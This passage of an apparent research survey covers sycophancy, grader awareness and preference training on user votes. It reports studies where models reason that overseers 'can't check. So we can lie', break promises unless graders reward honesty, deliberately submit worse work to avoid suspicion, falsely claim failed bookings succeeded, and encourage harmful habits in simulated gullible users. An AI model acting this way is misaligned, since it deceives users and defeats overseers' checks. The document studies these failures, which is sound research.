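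The biographies stated each user's education, so the study shows that models adapt to it but does not test whether they can infer it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may be the cause. Raters with less expertise probably reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and models may have learned to target such answers at people who seem less educated. The difference between the two sets of questions fits this explanation, because many people believe the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, but few believe the wrong options in a science exam.

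Other explanations also fit. The models did much better on SciQ overall, which left less room for a drop. A language model also tends to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a caricature of an uneducated villager may elicit the answers such a villager would give. Some of Claude's replies were in mock dialect, and the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the replies they checked to less educated users. A policy optimized for these users' approval would be unlikely to mock them. The researchers did not compare any model before and after preference training, which would have been the most direct test of their suggestion.

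Zhong and colleagues looked for adaptation in newer models by giving Claude 280 user identities, divided equally among ordinary Americans, well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, and celebrities from other fields. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. For the same users, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

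These averages are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. Sonnet 5's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points when the user was named as an Anthropic researcher known for her work on Claude's character. Her name lowered the same kind of confidence in 22 of 24 models from six model families. The models had to recognise her and work out what her name implied, so the study shows inference as well as adaptation. Very little of this inference was visible in the main runs, where Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials.

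The results could reflect caution in front of people who would notice overconfidence, though the study measured stated confidence, grades and the handling of borderline requests, not whether factual answers became less accurate. In a small pilot, the user's identity made no detectable difference on several more objective tasks, such as judging whether a transcript showed reward hacking.

A user's beliefs are easier to infer than her skill, because she often states them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same claims phrased as questions and as statements. The models showed almost no sycophancy when replying to the questions, but their replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the institute's scale. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a history with the user can also increase sycophancy.

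### When the user never sees the reply

A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may seem to be trying to please her. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this using multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly on its own. To each question they added a line in which the user said she believed a particular wrong answer. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its reply and might respond. In the other, they told it that only a private grader would see the reply and that the user could never find out what it was. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

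The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each model moved towards the user's wrong answer by a similar amount whether or not the user would see the reply. To check that the models had understood the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply. They also added a side bet in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply and the other earned a fixed number regardless. The models used information about the audience when it affected their points.

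The same false claim had more influence when the researchers attributed it to a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool than when they attributed it to the user. Sources with better stated records also had more influence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Models that resisted users more also tended to resist good sources more. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a trustworthy source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

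These findings are evidence against the idea that a model agrees because it expects to please this particular user. They are less informative about how the model came to agree so readily. If evaluators rewarded agreement during training, the model may have learned to go along with whatever a user asserts, and it would still do so when the user could not see the reply. Some of the results are consistent with this explanation, since an unsupported claim influenced the model more when it came from the user than when she attributed it to a friend or another person.

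The design also removed much of the incentive to please the user. The model was told in both conditions that only correctness counted, so even a model aiming for a high score had no reason to flatter her. A more direct test would score the reply by the user's satisfaction in one condition and by its correctness in the other. The experiment also varied only whether the user would see the reply, not how skilled she appeared.

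### Reasoning about the grader

Models sometimes reason openly about approval, though mostly about a grader's. They consider what will score an answer and what that scorer will reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how this reasoning grew during the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The paper uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they act on knowledge that their characters lack.

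Metagaming became more common during a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. It increased in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model referred to "reward" more often and began to search its working environment for a grader.

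By the time o3 was released, later training had reduced the share of samples with metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the large drop means that the model stopped thinking about oversight or stopped writing such thoughts down. Clear cases made up about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

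#### Changing what the model believes

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether its beliefs about a grader affect its behaviour, because it can mention the grader without acting on the thought, or act on a belief it never writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore changed the beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour. It trained two copies of a model on invented documents, written in the style of news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, while a rival authority favours the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

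The researchers could have put these claims in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test. They also needed the rival. Without one, a model that learned about the grader's taste and began to write compact lists might have assumed that users wanted them too. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team defines the grader gap for a feature *f*:

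$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{rival does not}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{rival wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the rival, and zero for one that ignores both. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

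They then tested versions of o3 saved at different points in its capability training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little. In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

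| Saved version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The belief that graders reward finishing the task therefore changed little, and almost the whole effect came from the belief that they reward honesty. The model kept its promises mainly when it expected a grader to reward honesty. This is good evidence that the model adapted its behavior to win approval, at least in a model that had not yet had safety training. However, the grader was automated, and the documents described what it rewarded.

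#### Awareness that stays unwritten

In June 2026, Anthropic reported related findings in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Its researchers examined a different version of the model working on coding tasks in training. They sampled 50 points in each piece of work and used a second program to translate the model's internal activity at those points into short descriptions. If the descriptions mentioned a grader, another Claude model labeled the awareness "nominal" if the model only registered that a grader existed, or "exploitative" if it considered how the grader would interpret what it did.

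Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's written reasoning. Exploitative awareness occurred almost entirely in tasks that Anthropic had already classed as likely to lead a model to exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds became more common during training. The translation program sometimes invents things, but a separate measurement of the model's internal activity supported its findings.

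The researchers also suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. The model then less often described minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell. These habits look like superficial appeals to a judge, since they raised the reward without clearly improving the work. The content of the model's solutions changed much less than their presentation.

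Grader awareness was low when the model did real work inside Anthropic, so the model can apparently tell training from use. This awareness was probably only part of the reason for the habits, because rewriting training tasks to look more like real use made the habits less common but reduced grader awareness only modestly. Anthropic found no reason in these results to worry about the model's alignment, but it recommends monitoring the effect. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports stronger effects in Qwen3.6-27B, where pushing the model's internal activity towards the idea of automated grading changed how often it told falsehoods and exploited its reward.

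### A grader's wishes and a grader's skill

To target a weak evaluator, a model must know which mistakes she misses as well as what she wants. Strong and weak evaluators may both want correct answers and differ only in which mistakes they catch. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader wanted but not its ability to detect errors. Anthropic's "exploitative" label covers thoughts about how a grader will read the work, which could include thoughts about what it will overlook, but the published results don't report those separately.

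The closest evidence is o3's reasoning in tests quoted by Schoen and Nitishinskaya. In one test, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had earlier submitted in private. Its reasoning included "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", and then noted the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets. In another test, its reasoning suggested that a language model might be scoring its answer for "believability". Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case from Anthropic, in which a Claude model that had gained access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

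The quotations are guesses about what an overseer can notice, which is part of the overseer's skill. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues also missed errors partly because they had too little time to check. But the quotations are chosen examples, with no figures for how often such thoughts occur. They also concern whether anyone will check at all, a simpler question than whether the person checking understands the subject.

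A model can tailor its writing to a crude grader once someone describes the grader to it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a set of tasks whose prompts describe a flawed scoring rule, such as grading a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b often exploited these rules, but did so less after training on a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. The model did not need to estimate the grader's skill, because the prompts described the flaw.

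Khursheed and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-20b and the versions trained on principles further training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Language-model monitors then caught a smaller share of the cheating by the versions trained on principles. The researchers ran the monitors on finished work and attribute the difference to which tasks those models cheated on, so the result is not evidence that the models estimated the monitors' skill and cheated only where the monitors were weak.

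Zhong and colleagues came closer to varying an evaluator's skill in one of their additional tests, which changed only the user's job and kept her name and employer the same. Claude was less confident about its own behaviour when her job was testing Claude models for misbehaviour than when she worked on computing infrastructure. Someone with the testing job is probably better at spotting false confidence, but she is also looking for faults, so her skill and her wishes changed together. For some of the invented users, Claude wrote about being evaluated in up to 48% of its responses. The effect was much weaker with reasoning switched off.

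Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about their grader's skill could show whether the model uses an estimate of that skill or only its knowledge of what the grader wants. Both copies would learn that the grader wants correct answers. One would also learn that the grader is a specialist who works through every step, and the other that the grader is a hurried reader who looks only at the conclusion. If the copy with the hurried grader made more well-presented mistakes on the same problems, it would be using an estimate of skill. None of these studies ran that comparison.

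## Training that singles out users who are easily persuaded

A model that can tell its users apart may still treat them all alike. To test whether training on users' votes changes this, researchers have to train a model on a mixed group of users and compare the replies each kind of user gets. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their model learned to encourage gambling, drug use and other harmful behaviour in the few simulated users who rewarded this, and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

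### How the simulated users voted

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model that had already undergone safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for its conversations. A second language model served as the evaluator. It read each conversation and a description of what the user wanted, then predicted how the user would rate the latest reply on a scale from 1 to 10.

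Real users seldom vote, and the language models imitated this poorly. Williams and colleagues therefore ranked the conversations by predicted rating and treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up votes and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down votes, which gave ten of each from 160 conversations. They trained the policy on these votes with KTO, had the updated policy hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

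| Conversation | What earned a high rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user struggles with a habit such as drinking or theft | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: a tool fails while the policy is booking a ticket or table | No mention of an error | To pretend that the booking had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
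| Action advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge her towards it |
| Politics: a user asks about a contested topic | Agreement with her views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first runs, every user voted this way. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost every conversation outside action advice.

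Parts of the design made this easier than it would be in real life. In the action-advice conversations, users who took the harmful action enjoyed themselves and rated the policy highly, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The booking assistant was told in its instructions that users could not see error messages and would not learn of an error unless it mentioned one, so the policy did not have to discover this itself.

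### A vulnerable minority of 2%

Probably not everyone who talks to a therapist wants bad advice, so for the therapy conversations Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. They call a user "gameable" if a model can win her approval by harmful means. In conversations about overspending, for instance, they told the evaluator that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm her decision to overspend, and that a non-gameable user wanted it to tell her not to. The policy did not receive these instructions, only background notes on each user. These mentioned traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot for gameable users, and described the others as people who make their own decisions.

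At first, the policy gives both groups sensible advice, but its replies vary at random and some are slightly more encouraging than others. Gameable users rate the more encouraging replies highly, so these may become thumbs-up examples, while the same replies to non-gameable users may become thumbs-down examples. KTO then makes encouragement more likely after notes that describe a gullible user and less likely after notes that describe an independent one. The next round starts from the updated policy, whose most encouraging replies are slightly more encouraging than before. Because the notes are part of the input, the policy can learn both behaviors, and ratings from the non-gameable majority don't limit how encouraging it becomes toward the gameable minority.

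The researchers ran this training with different proportions of gameable users. With only 2%, or about three users in every 160 conversations, the policy still learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving normally with the rest. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the proportion fell.

In one comparison, a policy trained with 10% gameable users changed its advice based only on how a user's notes described him. The user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days, asked whether a small dose would help him through the working week. When his notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the policy told him that he needed the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it challenged the idea and suggested exercise or meditation.

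In this comparison, the researchers also asked the model to write down its reasons before replying. With the dependent version of the man, its reasons included "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This may not reflect a deliberate strategy, because the instructions repeatedly pressed the model for its deepest motive and it had never reasoned in writing during training. Most of its explanations appealed to the user's own good. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and leave open whether it reflects the cause of the behaviour. The difference in the replies is better evidence of targeting than the stated reasons.

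#### Without the word "gullible"

A note that a user is gullible is almost an instruction to the policy, so the researchers tried four other ways of distinguishing the groups, this time with half of the users gameable.

In one version, the notes were removed, but gameable users clearly asked in their messages for permission to give in. The policy learned to target them faster than before. In another version, the two groups' messages were hard to tell apart. The policy had difficulty targeting gameable users when it had to reply to the first message, but did so easily after the user had written a second.

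In the third version, gameable and non-gameable users started with identical messages, so the policy could only tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users. The policy clearly couldn't identify gameable users reliably, and a fair number of non-gameable users got harmful advice as a result. If fewer users had been gameable, these errors would have lowered the policy's average approval more, so it would probably have been more cautious.

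The last version kept the notes, but the groups now differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users liking red and the others liking blue. The policy learned from this cue faster than from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because telling a safety-trained model that someone is gullible makes it more careful at first. The policy can therefore learn from a cue unrelated to vulnerability, as long as the cue correlates with the votes.

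The researchers also trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose sharply in these too, so the problem is not limited to one small model. However, they did not repeat the test with a 2% minority in these runs.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions with and without the user's guess. In the other, it comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that the user says she likes or wrote. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences. The scores often hardly changed even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

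The tests don't trigger the behaviour because they contain no users who resemble the gameable ones. The behaviour did extend beyond the exact situations in training, as a policy trained only on action advice also lied consistently about failed bookings. A language-model judge could detect the cruder harm in therapy talk and politics when given conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has access to such conversations, so an outside tester would have to guess which kind of user to imitate.

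### Two attempted fixes

Developers often mix safety examples into later training so that a model does not lose its earlier caution. The researchers tried this with two public datasets of preferences about harmless answers. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the fix worked.

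The other fix was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and remove it if the policy's replies were harmful. The researchers tried versions of this filter with a simple instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, as well as a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

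In the booking task, the filter changed the kind of harm. Without it, the policy told users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, the policy largely stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for example by suggesting other dates or destinations without mentioning the error. A user would soon discover that a ticket was missing, but she might never notice that the policy had steered her. The filter didn't prevent this even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

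Filters failed in two ways. In booking and action advice, GPT-4o-mini let many subtly harmful conversations through, and the policy learned from them, much as policies learn the errors that a weak judge misses. In conversations about therapy and politics, those that passed were mostly harmless, yet the policy still learned to behave harmfully. It seems to have extrapolated from borderline examples. If so, even an accurate filter would need to remove replies that are acceptable in themselves.

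### A repeat with eleven models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) reused three of the four settings to find out which models are most prone to targeting. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, again on ratings from simulated users, half of them gameable. For action advice and politics, they had a language model reword some of the users' messages so that the two groups differed in style, and the policy had to infer from the writing alone who was gameable.

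A separate judge scored each reply for how far it encouraged the harmful plan or echoed the user's politics. The measure of targeting is the score for gameable users minus the score for the others, at its largest point during training:

$$\text{gap} = \text{harm}_{\text{gameable}} - \text{harm}_{\text{non-gameable}}$$

| Conversation | Sign that a user is gameable | Correlation between model size and gap |
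|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Character traits in the notes | −0.84 |
| Action advice | Writing that seeks approval | +0.81 |
| Politics | Writing that shows fixed political views | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted vulnerable users less in therapy talk but more in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting step by step. Telling the policy that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between model size and targeting. When they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the difference in writing style, the results came close to those for therapy talk. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. An ordinary chatbot is rarely told that a user is vulnerable, so the settings where the model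 has to infer it are probably more realistic.

The protection in therapy talk came from safety training, not model size. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no such training showed gaps about as large as those of the smallest chat models. The protection could also fail late in training, without early signs. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the gap did not increase during the first half of training but later became larger than in two smaller models.

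The training method may have helped the larger models too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could only reinforce behaviour the policy already showed fairly often. The original study picked the best and worst of 160 conversations, which gave a rare harmful reply a much better chance of entering the training data.

Most safety tests run before training failed to predict which models would target users. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted targeting well in action advice, less clearly in politics, and not at all in therapy talk.

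The follow-up also shows that a policy can please gameable users without harming them. In politics, agreement with the user explained 65% of the variation in gameable users' ratings. Harmful encouragement explained 29% in action advice and only 5% in therapy talk, partly because the therapy replies were mostly safer to begin with. In both advice settings, asking users questions also raised the ratings they gave. A policy that learned to ask questions first would have less to gain from harmful encouragement.

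All of this evidence comes from simulated ratings rather than real users, and those ratings are uncertain. A second language model that rated the same replies agreed poorly with the one that supplied the reward. All 11 models are also small and old by current standards.

### Gullible users and unskilled ones

A gameable user may still be a capable evaluator. In the therapy conversations, she votes for encouragement because she wants it, and she may know that gambling is ruining her. Nothing in the simulation makes her miss an error, so the problem is what she wants, or that she prefers relief now to health later.

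The booking task is closer to a case of unskilled evaluators. The user gives a high rating because she believes she has a ticket, and would withdraw the rating if she learned the truth. But every user in that task was equally unable to see the failed booking, so the policy could not single anyone out. Williams and colleagues therefore showed that training can target people with harmful wishes and can produce lies to people who lack information. They did not show that it can teach a policy to lie selectively to the people least able to detect the lies.

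The favourite-colour test gives some reason to expect that preference training could single out users who are easily persuaded. If weak evaluators reliably preferred a wrong answer to a correct one, and their wording identified them, the same training should be able to link that wording to the preference for wrong answers. Both conditions are harder to meet outside a simulation. The lay people in the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, for instance, did not prefer inaccurate answers, and real cues are much less reliable than a preference for red that always accompanies the same kind of vote.

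### A hidden sales goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study that involved no training, examines the separate question of whether models exploit a lack of knowledge once they have a motive. It tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. The researchers recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no goal, then told it, in instructions the customer could not see, to get her to take the other one. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave her tight budget as the reason.

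Each customer disclosed one fact about herself. For every vulnerable customer there was a matched one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the disclosed fact as a reason or as pressure to take the option being sold. With *e* as the share of exploitative replies, the targeting effect is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{no goal}})_{\text{vulnerable}} - (e_{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{no goal}})_{\text{matched}}$$

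The effects in the table are in percentage points, and a positive value means the goal increased exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for the matched ones. For the middle column, the instructions also promised the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

| What the customer disclosed | Nine open models, plain goal | Nine open models, goal with points | Six closed models, plain goal |
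|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 | +11.6 | +8.7 |
| Tight money | +10.4 | +15.8 | +9.0 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −8.4 | −6.8 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Models exploited customers' distress and money worries, but they exploited a stated lack of knowledge less than stated expertise. Telling them to think about the customer's beliefs increased this difference. If models naturally treated ignorance as an opportunity, they should have exploited it more than expertise.

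However, the measure only counts replies that openly use the disclosed fact. Expertise may have produced more exploitative replies because "since you know about cars, you can skip the inspection" is an easier argument to make than "since you know nothing about cars, you can skip the inspection." A model could also exploit ignorance without mentioning it, by giving a weaker argument to someone who won't notice, and this would not count. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether customers with little knowledge received less accurate information.

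The models differed greatly. Gemini 3.6 Flash had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money, while GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4 mini promoted it in 31.3% of replies under the plain goal, but exploited customers who were short of money less than those who weren't. Because the goal came from an instruction and not from customers' votes, these figures show how models behave when given a goal of selling, but not whether preference training would give them one.

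The same study suggests that filters would have trouble with this behaviour. Language-model judges without special training distinguished exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk with at most 62% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they could also read the customer's message. They did considerably worse on a type of vulnerability absent from their training.

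### Evidence from real users

Nobody appears to have repeated the targeting experiment with real users. Williams and colleagues explain that this would be expensive and ethically doubtful, since it would mean releasing a model that might learn to harm people. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases fit their result, but there are too few to establish that the training was responsible.

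The best data on real votes come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

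In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model on invented prompts. Although the model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

Two conditions for targeting therefore exist outside the laboratory, since some users are vulnerable and risky conversations win approval. But people who confide in a chatbot may vote more generously whatever it replies. The study did not compare each reply with a safer one shown to the same user, or test whether training on the votes would make a model treat vulnerable users differently. Severely vulnerable users are also much rarer than in the simulation, at one in 300 compared with 2%.

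In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how models changed real people's beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They did not train a model on the participants' votes, so their study leaves the same gap.

Developers who have trained on real votes report cruder problems. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that training on users' heart reactions made the model say goodbye more often, and that giving the hearts a more moderate weight kept the goodbyes from becoming repetitive. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in public use, describes models that predict users' thumbs-up votes as unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. Users often voted only on the final answer and not on a useful clarifying question that came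 before it, so the predictors favoured long answers over questions. The share of positive votes also differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well based mostly on the type of conversation rather than the reply. The developers now use these predictors only to help rank sampled replies.

A predictor rewards targeting only if its scores depend on the combination of user and reply, so that encouragement scores higher than caution for one person and lower for another. A predictor that only recognises happy users doesn't do this, because it raises the score of every reply they get by the same amount. Developers could check their own predictors by scoring the same two replies with different user histories and seeing whether the higher-scoring reply changes.

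### When a few votes change everyone's answers

A small group of users can also affect a model without being singled out. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a user who gets a model to sometimes produce a false statement and votes for it whenever it appears. After training on these votes, the model repeated the falsehood to other people.

In one test, the falsehood was that an invented animal exists. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 votes, a tenth of them malicious. The model chose the false statement over the true one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the malicious user had phrased her requests. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

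The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. For false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false version from 34% before training to 73% after. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary votes did not counteract the malicious ones because the ordinary votes were about other subjects. The malicious user was in effect the only voter on the subject of the false claim. A weak evaluator who honestly votes for a mistake on an obscure topic could have a similar influence, although her votes would rarely be as numerous or as consistent.

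The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It mostly went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 votes were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was an exception. It appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 malicious votes, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely.

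## Choosing product releases by mass user votes

User votes can also shape a product without being used in training. A developer often builds several candidate versions of a model, lets users compare them and releases the one they like best, which can favour surface appeal.

Suppose the candidates differ in quality, with a standard deviation of σ_q, and independently in surface appeal, with a standard deviation of σ_s. If users' approval is the sum of the two and both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's expected lead that comes from quality is

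$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

Candidates that share a starting model probably have much the same knowledge and differ more in tone and format. If they differ twice as much in surface appeal as in quality, only a fifth of the winner's lead over the average candidate comes from quality. Testing 27 candidates instead of three raises the winner's average lead from 0.85 to about 2.0 standard deviations but leaves this share unchanged.

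Selection is less powerful than training in that it can only pick from behaviour some candidate already shows. But it relies on an average across users, which would also favour a candidate that gave careful users sound answers and everyone else merely persuasive ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used votes both to train and to select an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its existing rewards, and also changed how the model handled user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

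Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had in-house experts talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by how users respond to them. The A/B test measured thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The automatic tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

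OpenAI then chose to release the update, which had good results, rather than hold it back because of a few testers' impressions. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

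The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted the same kind of vote that the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. It did not publish the results, so the size of the users' preference is unknown. Its explanation of the cause is an early assessment.

OpenAI trusted users' votes over experts' doubts and regretted it, but this does not show that the users were less skilled. None of the experts explicitly reported sycophancy in their testing, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The two groups also had different tasks. The experts knew OpenAI's written standard for its models' behaviour, which discourages sycophancy, and were looking for problems. The users were using the model for their own purposes, and they might enjoy a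 compliment in one reply and tire of compliments only after many more.

Some users may have liked the warmer tone and would have stood by their votes, in which case the disagreement was a matter of taste. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem after the release, once many more users had tried the model.

OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

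### How a voting leaderboard ranks models

Public leaderboards let users compare models from different companies. The best known started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in early 2026. At the time, it reported more than five million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

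*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the basic procedure. A visitor asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals which models they were. To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, as reward models do, but gives each model a single rating *R* instead of scoring each answer. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is

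$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A model with a five-point lead over another wins about 51% of their comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Small leads may be due to chance, so Arena's *ranking method* also gives the best and worst rank each model could have within the margin of error.

Arena corrects for some kinds of surface appeal, such as length, headings and lists, by adding measured features of the answers to the formula, a method it calls style control. With one such feature *x*, for example length, the formula becomes

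$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_A-\theta_B)+\gamma\,(x_A-x_B)$$

Here γ measures how strongly the feature sways voters, and θ is the model's strength after accounting for the feature. Arena ranks models by θ. When the operators introduced style control in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Arena later examined emotional expressiveness in a similar way, but confident false statements can't be counted as simply as headings. Style control can also overcorrect if longer answers are often more complete, because removing the effect of length then takes away some credit that a model deserves. It also uses the same γ for all voters, although skilled and unskilled voters may respond to length differently.

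Arena continues to find new biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats in which the site had inserted a comparison between two models. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

### Private tests and the Llama 4 dispute

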